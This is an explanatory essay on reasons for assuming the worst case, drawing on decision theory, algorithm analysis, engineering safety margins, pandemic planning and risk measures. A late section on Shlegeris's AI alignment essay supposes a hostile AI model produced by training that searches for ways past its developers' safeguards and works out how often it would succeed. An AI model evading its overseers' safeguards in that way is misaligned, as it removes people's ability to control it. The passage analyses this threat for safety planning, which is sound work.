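Good outcomes still count when worse ones are given more weight. Suppose a job at a new company has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01. If we square the probability of getting at least each utility, the job's value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.1, which is still well above the worst outcome of 1.

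Risk-avoidance lowers the probability of harm at which a precaution is worth taking. If a precaution reduces utility by 1 and always prevents a harm of 100, someone who maximises expected utility takes it when the probability of harm, *p*, is above 1 per cent. A risk-avoidant person who squares the probability of avoiding the harm gives the harm a weight of 1 − (1 − *p*)². They take the precaution when *p* is above about 0.5 per cent, where that weight reaches 0.01.

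Extra weight on worse outcomes matters less when a gamble is repeated. Most people might take a certain $4 over a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. If utility is proportional to money, the toss is worth only $2.50 when probabilities are squared. But 100 tosses will probably pay close to $500, and the whole series is worth about $472 by the same method, compared with $400 for taking the certain payment each time. Risk avoidance therefore matters most for large decisions that people face only once, such as choosing a career.

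Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but not maximin, which gives no weight to the chance of doing well. As a rough limit, she suggests a reasonable person might give the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half.

### Taking risks for other people

Buchak argues that when people choose for somebody whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before setting off, but doesn't need their permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. Buchak admits having no explanation for this asymmetry, though it fits how most people judge such cases.

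Buchak applies the principle to climate policy, with invented figures. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, and limiting them cuts this to 1 per cent. Drastic warming has a utility of −10,000 for future people and −1,000 for present people. Without drastic warming, everyone has a utility of 500 if emissions are unrestricted and 0 if they are limited. Buchak evaluates the two policies using *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 as an example of a very risk-avoidant attitude.

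| | Unrestricted | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, expected utility | **−25** | −100 |
| Future people, REU | −764 | **−248** |
| Present people, expected utility | **425** | −10 |
| Present people, REU | **319** | −25 |

Present people prefer unrestricted emissions even if they are very risk-avoidant, but future people who are very risk-avoidant prefer limits. Buchak concludes that governments should limit emissions, because future people are numerous and have more to lose, and nobody knows their attitudes to risk. The argument requires the chance of disaster to be more than negligible and accounts for the cost of limits. It also depends on treating people whose attitudes to risk are unknown as unusually cautious, and on giving future people's interests about as much weight as those of people alive now.

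### Does learning the probability remove the reason for caution?

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak compares risk-avoidance with ambiguity aversion, which applies when probabilities are unknown. Either attitude can support paying special attention to the worst case, but new information affects them differently.

Suppose a regulator thinks the chance of a loss of 1,000 is between 0 and 4 per cent, and can prevent the loss for 30. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which uses the least favourable probability, gives an expected loss of 40, so the regulator pays. If research then shows that the chance is exactly 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 20 and the regulator stops paying. A risk-avoidant regulator who squares the probability of avoiding the loss gives the loss a weight of 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent. The weighted loss is 39.6, so this regulator still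 pays.

Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both the precautionary principle and Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Someone who gives priority to the worst off because they are badly off should not stop doing so after learning how many there are. This is persuasive for the difference principle but less so for precaution, because many regulators would see it as a good reason to relax if research showed that a danger was less likely than they feared.

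The two attitudes can also lead to the same choice. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) shows that either attitude can be a reason to divide a donation among several charities.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends expected utility, worries in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) that a risk-avoidant person's preferences don't match their own estimates of value. The student in Buchak's example estimates the value of music at 1 and of law at 0.99, but still prefers law. Buchak can reply that the average is not all that matters to someone who will have only one career.

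Pettigrew also argues that expected utility can explain cautious choices if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Failing as a musician after giving up an almost certain career in law may be worse than simply failing. If that failure has a utility of −1 instead of 0, the expected utility of music falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and law is the better choice without special weighting.

That is plausible if the student would feel such regret. But if people may redescribe outcomes however they like, expected utility theory can fit any choice, a complaint made by Buchak and others. John Broome proposed a limit under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this limit because an irrational person might care about a difference that no rational person would.

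Rachael Briggs argues that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. The coin tosses show how this can happen. The person who refuses one toss should accept 100, so they cannot judge each toss separately. Buchak replies to both critics in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintaining that risk-avoidant people are rational and that expected utility cannot capture their preferences.

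Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's use of the theory to choose principles of justice. Like Rawls, Buchak imagines people choosing without knowing what place in society they will have. But Buchak's choosers assume they are equally likely to be any member of the society, and they give extra weight to the worse places. They therefore need to know how many people will be in each class, which Rawls's choosers do not need to know.

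Suppose one system produces classes with utilities of 1, 5 and 10, and another gives everyone 5. If 20 per cent of people are in the lowest class, 20 per cent in the middle and 60 per cent at the top, squaring the probability of reaching at least each higher class gives the unequal system a value of 1 + 0.8² × 4 + 0.6² × 5 = 5.36, so the people in Buchak's model choose it. If 60 per cent are in the lowest class and 20 per cent in each of the others, its value is 1.84, and they choose the equal system. Under maximin, they would choose the equal system in both cases.

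Weithman doubts that anyone could predict the class sizes, which depend on people's tastes, the available technology and how labour markets work. Buchak answers that if people could know the sizes, the information would not bias them towards their own interests, so there would be no reason to withhold it. Weithman replies that basic principles of justice must do more than avoid bias, because people also use them to criticise their society. If a class is large because employers have unfair power over workers, people cannot condemn that unfairness using a principle chosen by taking the size of the class for granted.

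This is a good objection to basing a society's most fundamental principles on such forecasts. It does not refute risk-avoidance as a guide to narrower decisions, and Weithman leaves open whether Buchak's approach could work for sharing scarce medical resources or for climate policy.

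## When the worst case simplifies the analysis or directs effort

The worst case can be worth studying even when everyone agrees that it is unlikely, because it can simplify the analysis. For example, an engineer might check whether a balcony can hold people standing shoulder to shoulder. If it can, it can hold any party the owners are likely to give, and the engineer doesn't have to predict how many guests will come.

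### Solving the hardest case

A cryptographer who assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message uses the same shortcut. Shlegeris points out that this assumption makes the research useful whether or not it succeeds. The cryptographer either finds a method that also works against every weaker eavesdropper or learns that people will have to keep eavesdroppers away from the messages some other way.

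Similarly, when some AI researchers design a way to train rare bad behaviour out of a model, they may assume they have no tools for inspecting its internal workings. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't depend on them.

The shortcut works only if the hard case includes the easier ones, as it does with eavesdroppers. A coat made for the coldest night of the year, for example, is no use in July. Cost also matters. Encryption is cheap enough to use on every message. The town's high flood wall would keep out a mild flood too, but it would cost 40 million, and in a mild flood the town would have lost no money by doing nothing.

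The introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020) gives similar reasons why computer scientists usually judge an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, by its slowest case. People can use an algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee without working out which inputs matter in their application. Worst-case analysis is also often mathematically easier than average-case analysis, which requires specifying how likely each input is. Finally, many basic problems have algorithms with excellent worst-case guarantees.

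### When one component feeds another

Worst-case guarantees are especially useful when one program's output is another's input. A simple version of quicksort takes the first item in a list, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then sorts each group the same way. For a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons. If the items are already in order, nothing belongs before the first item, so each division removes only one item and the program makes about 500 billion comparisons.

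A programmer who tested quicksort on random lists might connect it to a database that supplies names in alphabetical order. Both programs would work as their makers described, but together they would run 20,000 times slower than expected. Merge sort never needs more than 20 million comparisons to sort a million items, so the programmer could connect it to a database that supplies names in any order.

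The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes this argument in *The Power of Noise*. A *modular* program is one that people can use without knowing how the rest of the system works, and Steinhardt says that requiring inputs to follow a probability distribution is the opposite of modular. A commenter pointed out in response that a program may declare what inputs it accepts, but some declarations are easier to check than others. A program can check that a list has at most a million items, but it can't determine from one list what distribution it came from.

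A programmer can sometimes remove the need to check by having quicksort choose its dividing item at random each time. It then makes about 25 million comparisons on average, whatever order the list is in. As with the guard and the two sites, randomness helps because no fixed input is bad for every random choice.

Guarantees are also easy to combine. If one component always finishes within 2 seconds and the next within 3, the pair always finishes within 5. If each meets its limit only 99 per cent of the time, the pair can miss the 5-second limit up to 2 per cent of the time. Average times can also be added, but only if the second component's average holds for the inputs the first supplies.

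The drawback is that the guaranteed limit for a long chain can be far above anything that happens in practice. If 100 components each take 1 millisecond on average and never more than 10, the whole chain averages 100 milliseconds but has a guaranteed limit of 1,000.

### The simplex method

An algorithm can have a bad worst case and still be a good algorithm. *Linear programming* is the task of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all linear. For example, a factory might need to decide how much of each product to make from fixed supplies of labour and timber. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, with a best plan at one of its corners. The *simplex method* starts at one corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. Each move is a *pivot*, and a *pivot rule* determines which edge to follow.

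In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which one common pivot rule makes the simplex method visit every corner. In *n* dimensions this takes 2^*n* − 1 pivots. In 50 dimensions, a computer making a million pivots a second would need about 36 years.

Researchers then found bad examples for many other pivot rules. *U-Examples* (2026) cites papers on the worst cases of the steepest-edge rule and of rules that choose edges at random. A rule with such examples is not *polynomial*, because the number of pivots can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

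Yet the simplex method is usually fast. Other linear programming methods have polynomial worst cases, but *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes the simplex method as still an essential part of all linear programming software.

Mathematicians first tried to explain the simplex method's speed by proving that it runs in polynomial time on average over randomly generated problems. Spielman and Teng note in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that people did not think this explained the method's performance in practice. Practical problems, such as planning a factory's production, have structure that randomly generated problems lack.

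Spielman and Teng (2008), in a longer paper also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, developed an explanation they had first presented in 2001. Let *T*(*x*) be the time an algorithm takes on input *x*, let *g* be random noise from a bell curve, and let σ be the size of the noise. The two measures are:

- worst case: max_*x* *T*(*x*)
- smoothed: max_*x* E_*g*[*T*(*x* + σ*g*)]

In *smoothed analysis*, an imaginary opponent chooses the worst problem, and then small random errors change its data before the algorithm starts. This is ordinary worst-case analysis if the errors are zero, and close to an average over random problems if they are large enough to outweigh the opponent's choice.

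For example, suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm takes 1 second on most inputs but a million seconds, its worst case, on those in a range one-billionth wide. If random errors spread each input evenly over a range one-thousandth wide, even the worst choice of input has only a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the slow range, so the expected time is about 2 seconds. But if the slow range is a hundredth wide, an opponent can choose an input in the middle of it, and the algorithm will still take a million seconds despite the errors.

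Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method is polynomial under this measure, so the problems on which it is very slow must be rare, even near the worst one. Their original limit was still enormous. With *d* variables, *n* constraints and noise σ, it was proportional to σ^−30 *d*^55 *n*^86, so halving the noise raised it about a billionfold. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) lowered the limit to a number of pivots proportional to σ^−1/2 *d*^11/4 log(*n*)^7/4, which halving the noise raises by only about 40 per cent. They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

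But real problems do not always contain this noise. If making a chair uses no glass, its coefficient for glass is exactly zero, and measurement error does not make it slightly positive. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* therefore models how people write simplex software. These programs often make tiny random changes to a problem's limits, and the paper proves that a simplex method with such changes takes polynomial time on average, under its assumptions about the software and the data.

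### Impossible or too easy?

Commenters on Shlegeris's essay disagreed about whether worst-case assumptions make research easier. One wrote that they are often far easier to think about than realistic cases. Steinhardt replied that this depends on the field, and that in machine learning such assumptions usually make a problem impossible.

Steinhardt was referring to the *no free lunch theorems*, which concern how well learning works when nothing connects past examples to new ones. Suppose a program has to label ten new photographs as cats or dogs. There are 1,024 possible sets of correct labels. Whatever the program answers, one of those sets makes every answer wrong, and the program's average score across all the sets is five out of ten. Training can't improve either result if the correct labels can be anything.

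The alignment researcher David Dalrymple argued that the no free lunch theorems make worst-case problems too easy. If every program can score zero in the worst case, they are all tied for best, so researchers can choose any of them and stop. Dalrymple concluded, in a remark quoted in *What are the no free lunch theorems*, that researchers must study average cases to make progress. The essay adds that a general AI would not need the kind of generality that the theorems forbid.

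Steinhardt replied that the program with the best worst-case performance may be easy to find, but people want one whose performance is acceptable. A program that scores at least 60 per cent in every case also averages at least 60 per cent, so a worst-case target is never easier to meet than the same target for the average. Dalrymple agreed. The two had been discussing different tasks, since finding the program with the best worst case is different from finding one whose worst case is good enough.

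Another commenter suggested aiming for low regret, which is achievable even in the worst case. No program can guarantee good predictions, but some can guarantee to do almost as well as the best of several forecasters. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records makes, on average, at most about 34 more mistakes than the best of ten forecasters, whatever the answers turn out to be. If the best forecaster is wrong half the time, though, the program may be too.

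Steinhardt also described trying a compromise, which was to make a few statistical assumptions and assume the worst about everything else. But the statistical assumptions were unrealistic, and the method worked badly in practice.

An impossible goal can still be worth pursuing for a while. Steinhardt expected Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Shlegeris works, to fail to make a language model reliable against every adversarial input, but thought the researchers would learn interesting things by trying. Shlegeris defends a pessimistic assumption only until someone shows that it makes the problem impossible. Researchers then have to drop part of the assumption, and it helps to know which part is safest to drop.

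### Pessimistic estimates

Engineers often use the worst case to avoid a harder calculation. In a *bounding analysis*, they replace uncertain inputs with pessimistic values to get an upper limit on the risk.

Suppose a workshop of 5,000 cubic metres contains a 2-kilogram bottle of solvent, and the safe limit for the vapour is 500 milligrams per cubic metre. A safety officer assumes that the bottle breaks, all the solvent evaporates and no fresh air gets in. The concentration is then 2,000,000/5,000 = 400 milligrams per cubic metre. This is below the limit, so the officer doesn't need to know how fast the solvent evaporates or how well the fans work.

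With a 10-kilogram drum, the same calculation gives 2,000 milligrams, four times the limit. The drum may still be safe, because the fans might remove the vapour as fast as it forms. The officer therefore needs a better estimate, and can start with whichever assumption is easiest to check.

An upper limit is reliable only if every input is pessimistic enough. The officer assumed that the vapour would spread evenly through the room, but someone standing next to the broken bottle could breathe air well above the limit. The calculation supports a conclusion about the average air in the workshop, and the officer would need a separate calculation for the person cleaning up the spill.

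### Design-basis accidents

Nuclear regulators use a similar method. A *design-basis accident* is one that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. For many reactors, one such accident is a complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Engineers assume that outside power fails at the same time and that one important safety component doesn't work. In the United States, they must show, among other things, that the metal casing around the fuel stays below about 1,200°C.

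A design-basis accident is less severe than the worst accident imaginable. Designers usually leave out the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, for example, because they consider it too unlikely. They also have to choose how large an earthquake or flood to include, and the flood chosen for Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was too small.

Preparing for a very severe accident may not cover milder ones. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water slowly escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that if it could control those, it need not worry about lesser accidents. But a large break happens so fast that automatic systems have to deal with it, while a slow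 leak gives people time to intervene and make mistakes.

Pessimistic inputs can also hide how a nuclear plant would behave. American rules from the 1970s required analysts to assume that the fuel gave off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than a standard estimate gave. In 1988 the regulator began to allow realistic calculations instead, provided analysts accounted for the uncertainty in the result.

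### How caution compounds

Many risk estimates are products of several quantities. The dose of a pollutant that someone receives, for example, might be its concentration in the water, times the amount they drink, times the share their body absorbs. An analyst who uses a high value for each can get a result that is much more pessimistic than any of those values.

Suppose an estimate is the product of *n* independent lognormal inputs with the same spread, and the analyst sets each at its 95th percentile. The logarithm of each input is then 1.645 standard deviations above its average. These excesses add up to 1.645*n* times the standard deviation of one input's logarithm, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √*n* times as large as that of one input, so the logarithm of the estimate is 1.645√*n* of its own standard deviations above its average. With three inputs this is 2.85, or about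 the 99.8th percentile.

| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |

If the 95th percentile of each of three inputs is five times its median, multiplying those percentiles gives an estimate 5³ = 125 times the median product. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 16 times the median.

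The effect depends on the inputs being independent. If they always rise and fall together, setting each at its 95th percentile gives exactly the 95th percentile of the product. An analyst who wants a particular level of caution should therefore combine the whole distributions, usually by computer simulation, and read that level off the result. Multiplying high values is fine for showing that a risk is small enough to ignore.

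### Can prudence mislead regulators?

In 1986, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that pessimistic risk estimates distort regulation. Regulators use these estimates to decide which dangers to deal with first, but the estimates exaggerate some dangers more than others. The least understood dangers have the widest ranges of plausible estimates, so using the pessimistic end gives them higher priority.

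Suppose a well-studied chemical kills an expected 10 people a year, with an upper estimate of 12. A poorly studied one kills an expected 2, with an upper estimate of 40. If an agency can control only one and compares the upper estimates, it will choose the poorly studied chemical and save an expected 2 lives a year instead of 10. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report expected values and leave officials to decide how cautious to be.

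Adam Finkel replied in 1989 that critics had not shown that official estimates were too high overall. Some steps in the calculations were pessimistic, but others could make the risk look too small. For example, regulators often ignored unusually sensitive people and the ways chemicals can make each other more harmful. Finkel also defended cautious estimates when underestimating a risk would do more harm than overestimating it.

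Nichols and Zeckhauser are right that official estimates should not be used as they stand to rank chemicals, and there is even more reason not to if the estimates are too low for some chemicals and too high for others. But Finkel's reply is a good argument against correcting for caution by dividing every official figure by ten. Each correction requires evidence about that particular estimate, because a supposedly pessimistic calculation can easily include an optimistic step, as the example of the solvent in the workshop shows.

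A "best estimate" can also be too low if it means the median. In the three-input example, a few very large values raise the average product to about four times the median. A regulator who wants to minimise expected deaths needs the average.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

Governments also use bad scenarios to decide how much to prepare. British planners use a *reasonable worst case*, the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, a scenario that specifies the number of patients a week lets a hospital plan how many beds it needs.

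In July 2009, soon after a new strain of swine flu reached Britain, the government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. It assumed that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 per cent of those would die. Officials lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as they learned more. The official review of the response counted 457 deaths, less than 1 per cent of the July figure.

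Part of the gap came from multiplying two pessimistic inputs. A study of the outbreak in England later estimated that about 0.026 per cent of people who fell ill had died, roughly a thirteenth of the planning figure. Far fewer people also fell ill than expected.

The July figure was a level to prepare for, set when little was known about the virus, so the low death toll doesn't prove that the planners were wrong. But newspapers reported the figure much like a forecast. In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised how officials had communicated these scenarios and urged them to tell the public about the most probable outcomes.

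The opposite problem was more serious. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that a flu pandemic might kill up to 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease other than flu might kill up to 100. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The public inquiry into the pandemic reported in 2024 that planners had relied too heavily on single scenarios, especially flu, and on coping with a disaster instead of preventing it. It recommended that they consider a wider range of scenarios.

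As at Three Mile Island, the larger disaster did not include all the problems of a smaller one. The country's 2011 flu strategy treated attempts to stop the virus from spreading as a waste of resources. Planning for more flu deaths would have provided more hospital beds and mortuary space, but no system for tracing the contacts of people infected with a disease that might be stopped.

### Where extra work helps most

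People with limited time may also study a bad scenario because their work would make the most difference there. Yudkowsky gives the reasoning in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the MIRI dialogue about ordinary paranoia. In it, an investor asks a security expert to advise a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. The head of the company dismisses security worries, and the expert thinks the odds against secure drones are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but that would add only 4 chances in a million. If the company had started with a 15 per cent chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to 47 per cent.

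This pattern is a *logistic curve*. If *w* is the amount of useful work and *h* is the difficulty of the problem, the probability of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*h* − *w*)).

Each unit of work multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. A little more work therefore raises the probability of success, *p*, by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and 0.0099 when it is 1 or 99 per cent. The same extra work raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 or 99 per cent. The table shows the effect of work that improves the odds by a tenth.

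| Chance of success before | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 2.38 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.09 |

Shlegeris uses this curve to explain why some AI researchers who expect things to go well still concentrate on scenarios where they go badly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that making AI safe is easy and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard. The researcher expects people to succeed 99 per cent of the time in the easy case and half the time in the hard case. Work that helps only in the easy case has a value of 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. Work that helps only in the hard case has a value of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, almost three times as much, so the researcher should prepare for the hard case despite thinking it unlikely.

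For a pessimist, the same argument favours better scenarios. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people have only a 1 per cent chance of success, and a 10 per cent chance that the odds are even. The figures are the same as before, but the even odds are now the better scenario. This researcher should work on the assumption that the problem is easier than it looks.

The hard case also has to be likely enough to justify focusing on it. If the optimist gave it a probability below about 4 per cent, work on the easy case would be worth more, because work at even odds is at most 25 times as valuable as work on the easy case.

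One complication Steinhardt raised is that work may be more productive in some scenarios than in others. If success is 90 per cent likely, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at even odds, so the even-odds scenario has an advantage of only 2.8 to 1. A researcher who could improve the odds three times as fast in the easier scenario, perhaps because its problems are better understood, should work on that one.

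The value of working on a scenario also depends on how many people are already working on it. If everyone else is preparing for a scenario with even odds of success, the most useful work left may be on one that looks nearly hopeless or nearly safe. Suppose each new researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already working on that scenario. With 30 people on the even-odds scenario and 10 on one with a 90 per cent chance of success, a newcomer would do slightly more good by joining the 10.

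Much work also helps in more than one scenario. A researcher who trains students or builds an organisation doesn't have to choose between preparing for an easy future and preparing for a hard one. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that some failures are worse than others. If failure in one scenario would do five times as much harm, preventing it is worth five times as much, even if extra work changes its probability less.

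The figure of 25 also depends on the shape of the curve, which people usually assume rather than measure. If the combined effect of work and luck follows a bell curve instead, the advantage of even odds over a 1 per cent chance is about 15 to 1. Other problems have no such curve. On the computer network with 1,000 entry points, the last repair did far more than the first to keep the intruder out, so someone who gave up because the early repairs achieved so little would have missed the most important repair.

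## How the grounds are confused

Two people can make the same worst-case assumption for different reasons without noticing, partly because their calculations can produce the same number.

### Three ways to reach 28

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 crates. Ninety are sound, nine have a fault that will cost the buyer 10, and one has a fault that will cost 100. A buyer who picks a crate at random has an expected loss of 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9.

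A risk-averse buyer might look only at the worst 5 per cent of cases. These are the crate that costs 100 and four of the crates that cost 10, so their average cost is (100 + 4 × 10)/5 = 28. Financial analysts call this average the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.

A buyer who doubts the stated probabilities might allow for each being up to 20 times too low. In the worst distribution this permits, the chance of losing 100 rises from 1 to 20 per cent, and the chance of losing 10 is 80 per cent. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28.

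A buyer who orders five crates might also fear that the supplier will pick the worst five, which again cost an average of 28. This supplier is a limited adversary who can choose crates but not damage them. If the supplier picks the worst five of 100, a crate drawn at random from the order has a 1 in 5 chance of being any given one of those five, instead of the 1 in 100 chance it would have if the supplier picked at random. This twentyfold increase is why the calculations agree.

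The three buyers should respond differently to new information. An inspector might confirm how many crates are faulty, or the buyer might insist on choosing crates at random.

| Reason for using 28 | After the inspection | After drawing by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gives worse outcomes extra weight | 28 | 28 |
| Doubts the probabilities | 1.9 | 28 |
| Distrusts the supplier | 28 | 1.9 |

Buchak's formula also gives the risk-avoidant buyer's figure if *r* is zero for probabilities up to 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The chance of losing no more than 10 is 0.99, which gets a weight of 0.8, and the chance of losing nothing is 0.90, which gets a weight of zero. The value is −100 + 0.8 × 90 + 0 × 10 = −28.

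CVaR needs a careful definition when many cases have the same loss. Some people define it as the average of all losses at or above the 95th percentile. Here that percentile is 10, and ten crates cost at least that much, so the average is only 19. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that also works in such cases. For the worst 5 per cent, it is the smallest value, over all thresholds *t*, of

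*t* + E[(*L* − *t*)₊]/0.05,

where *L* is the loss and (*L* − *t*)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds *t*, or zero if it does not. The best threshold here is 10, which gives 10 + (0.01 × 90)/0.05 = 28.

### The general result

The agreement is an instance of a theorem about *coherent* measures of risk, a term from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. A coherent measure has four properties:

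- If one position never loses less than another, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

*On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) sets out the theorem. Apart from a technical condition about limits, a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a set of one distribution gives ordinary expected loss, and a set of every possible distribution gives the plain worst case. CVaR lies between them. If each probability can rise up to tenfold, the figure for the crates is 19. If each can rise up to a hundredfold, it is 100.

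Anyone who uses a coherent measure behaves as if they doubted the probabilities, even if they know them exactly. The measure determines a set of distributions but not the reason for using it.

The formulas can also combine reasons. If the supplier is dishonest one time in ten, the expected loss per crate is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 28 = 4.51. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that such a mixture is also the largest expected loss over a set of probability distributions. For the crates, that set contains every distribution in which each probability is between 0.9 and 2.9 times its stated value.

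Confusing the reasons for a worst-case assumption can lead people to correct for the same problem twice. Suppose an analyst doubles the probabilities of both faults because the records are poor, and a manager then averages the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The result is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = 46. This is reasonable if the manager is risk-averse. But if the manager uses the worst 5 per cent only because the records are poor, both people have corrected for the poor records.

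People also use worst-case calculations for convenience. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) used 300 months of returns to choose investments among ten assets, aiming for high returns with a low chance of losing money. Finding eight exact solutions took about 5.2 hours, while solving 600 worst-case versions took under ten minutes, and the better of these were nearly as good as the exact solutions. One method was based on the average of the worst months, as conditional value at risk (CVaR) is.

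When Bertsimas and colleagues randomly changed each return by up to 2 per cent, at least one worst-case method always beat the exact solutions. But the method based on the worst months also performed substantially worse, while another that had looked too cautious was hardly affected. An analyst who chooses a worst-case method for its speed therefore can't assume it gives the best protection against bad data.

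### Shlegeris's list and mistake

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because AI safety researchers were confusing several reasons for assuming the worst. The essay lists six reasons and, for five of them, describes how to answer the objection that a danger is far-fetched.

| Reason | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for failures | It is unusual, but I expect it because something is looking for it. |
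| Most possibilities are bad | I disagree, so let's discuss how common it is. |
| A general solution is wanted | Perhaps, but a solution to it should also work in easier cases. |
| Work there makes the most difference | Perhaps, but that is where I can help most. |
| There are many unlikely failures | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing many like it. |

The sixth reason is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. The essay gives no answer to this, but the natural one is to point to how similar plans turned out.

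Shlegeris admits to confusing the first two reasons until just before writing the essay. If training produced a hostile AI, it would search for ways past its developers' safeguards, so blocking only some of those ways would achieve little. Training itself, however, is not aimed at producing a hostile AI, so the risk at that stage depends on how often hostile models result. If half the models it might produce are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one.

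Suppose training produces a hostile model 1 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 possible ways past the safeguards, ten work. A hostile model can test 500 of the 1,000, so it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, like the intruder on the computer network. The chance of harm is therefore about 1 per cent. Developers could reduce it to 0.5 per cent by halving the chance that training produces a hostile model, but only to 0.97 per cent by blocking five of the ten ways that work.

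The confusion can cause mistakes in both directions. Someone who treats training as an adversary will think that halving the frequency of hostile models is almost useless. Treating a hostile model as a random process will make them feel safe because only a small fraction of its possible actions would be disastrous.

In ordinary software, several reasons can support the same cautious habit. Users trying to get what they want often find unusual inputs that break a program, even though they don't mean to. A program that depends on many components also has many chances to fail. One software engineer who commented on the essay had worked on an app that relied on a dozen outside services and was often down, although each service worked at least 95 per cent of the time. If each worked exactly 95 per cent of the time and failures were independent, all twelve would be working at once only 54 per cent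 of the time.

One reviewer of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* had not realised they were confused about the topic and found that the essay gave them a good framework. Another called it a banal list with no unifying principle. They thought the planning fallacy seemed tacked on, and that the essay listed things to say in an argument without explaining the deeper differences between the reasons.

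The critic's complaint about structure is fair, because Phuong's division between what to believe and where to direct effort is the nearest the essay comes to a principle, and it appears only at the end. But the answers are more useful than the critic allows, because they show who can concede that a danger is unlikely and who has to dispute it. More seriously, the list omits most of the reasons decision theorists discuss, such as unknown probabilities and differences in how much harm each kind of error does.

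### Sunstein's four conditions

Regulators can confuse maximin with ordinary cost–benefit analysis because the two often recommend the same precaution. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but describes four conditions that make it attractive. The table illustrates these conditions with invented losses.

| Condition | Possible losses | Expected loss |
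|---|---|---|
| The worst case is very bad and fairly likely | 10% chance of 1,000 | 100 |
| The worst case is very unlikely but enormous | 0.01% chance of 1,000,000 | 100 |
| The losses have a heavy tail | 1% chance of 1,000, 0.1% of 10,000, 0.01% of 100,000 and 0.001% of 1,000,000 | 40 |
| The probabilities are unknown | 1,000,000, with unknown probability | Unknown |

Suppose a precaution costs 30 and prevents all the losses in any one row. In the first three rows, a regulator who minimises expected loss will pay for it, and so will one who follows maximin. If the price rises to 200, only the maximin regulator will still pay in those rows. Only unknown probabilities justify maximin itself. In the other three cases, the regulator has a good reason to prevent the worst case at a price of 30, but could pay far too much by mistaking that reason for maximin.

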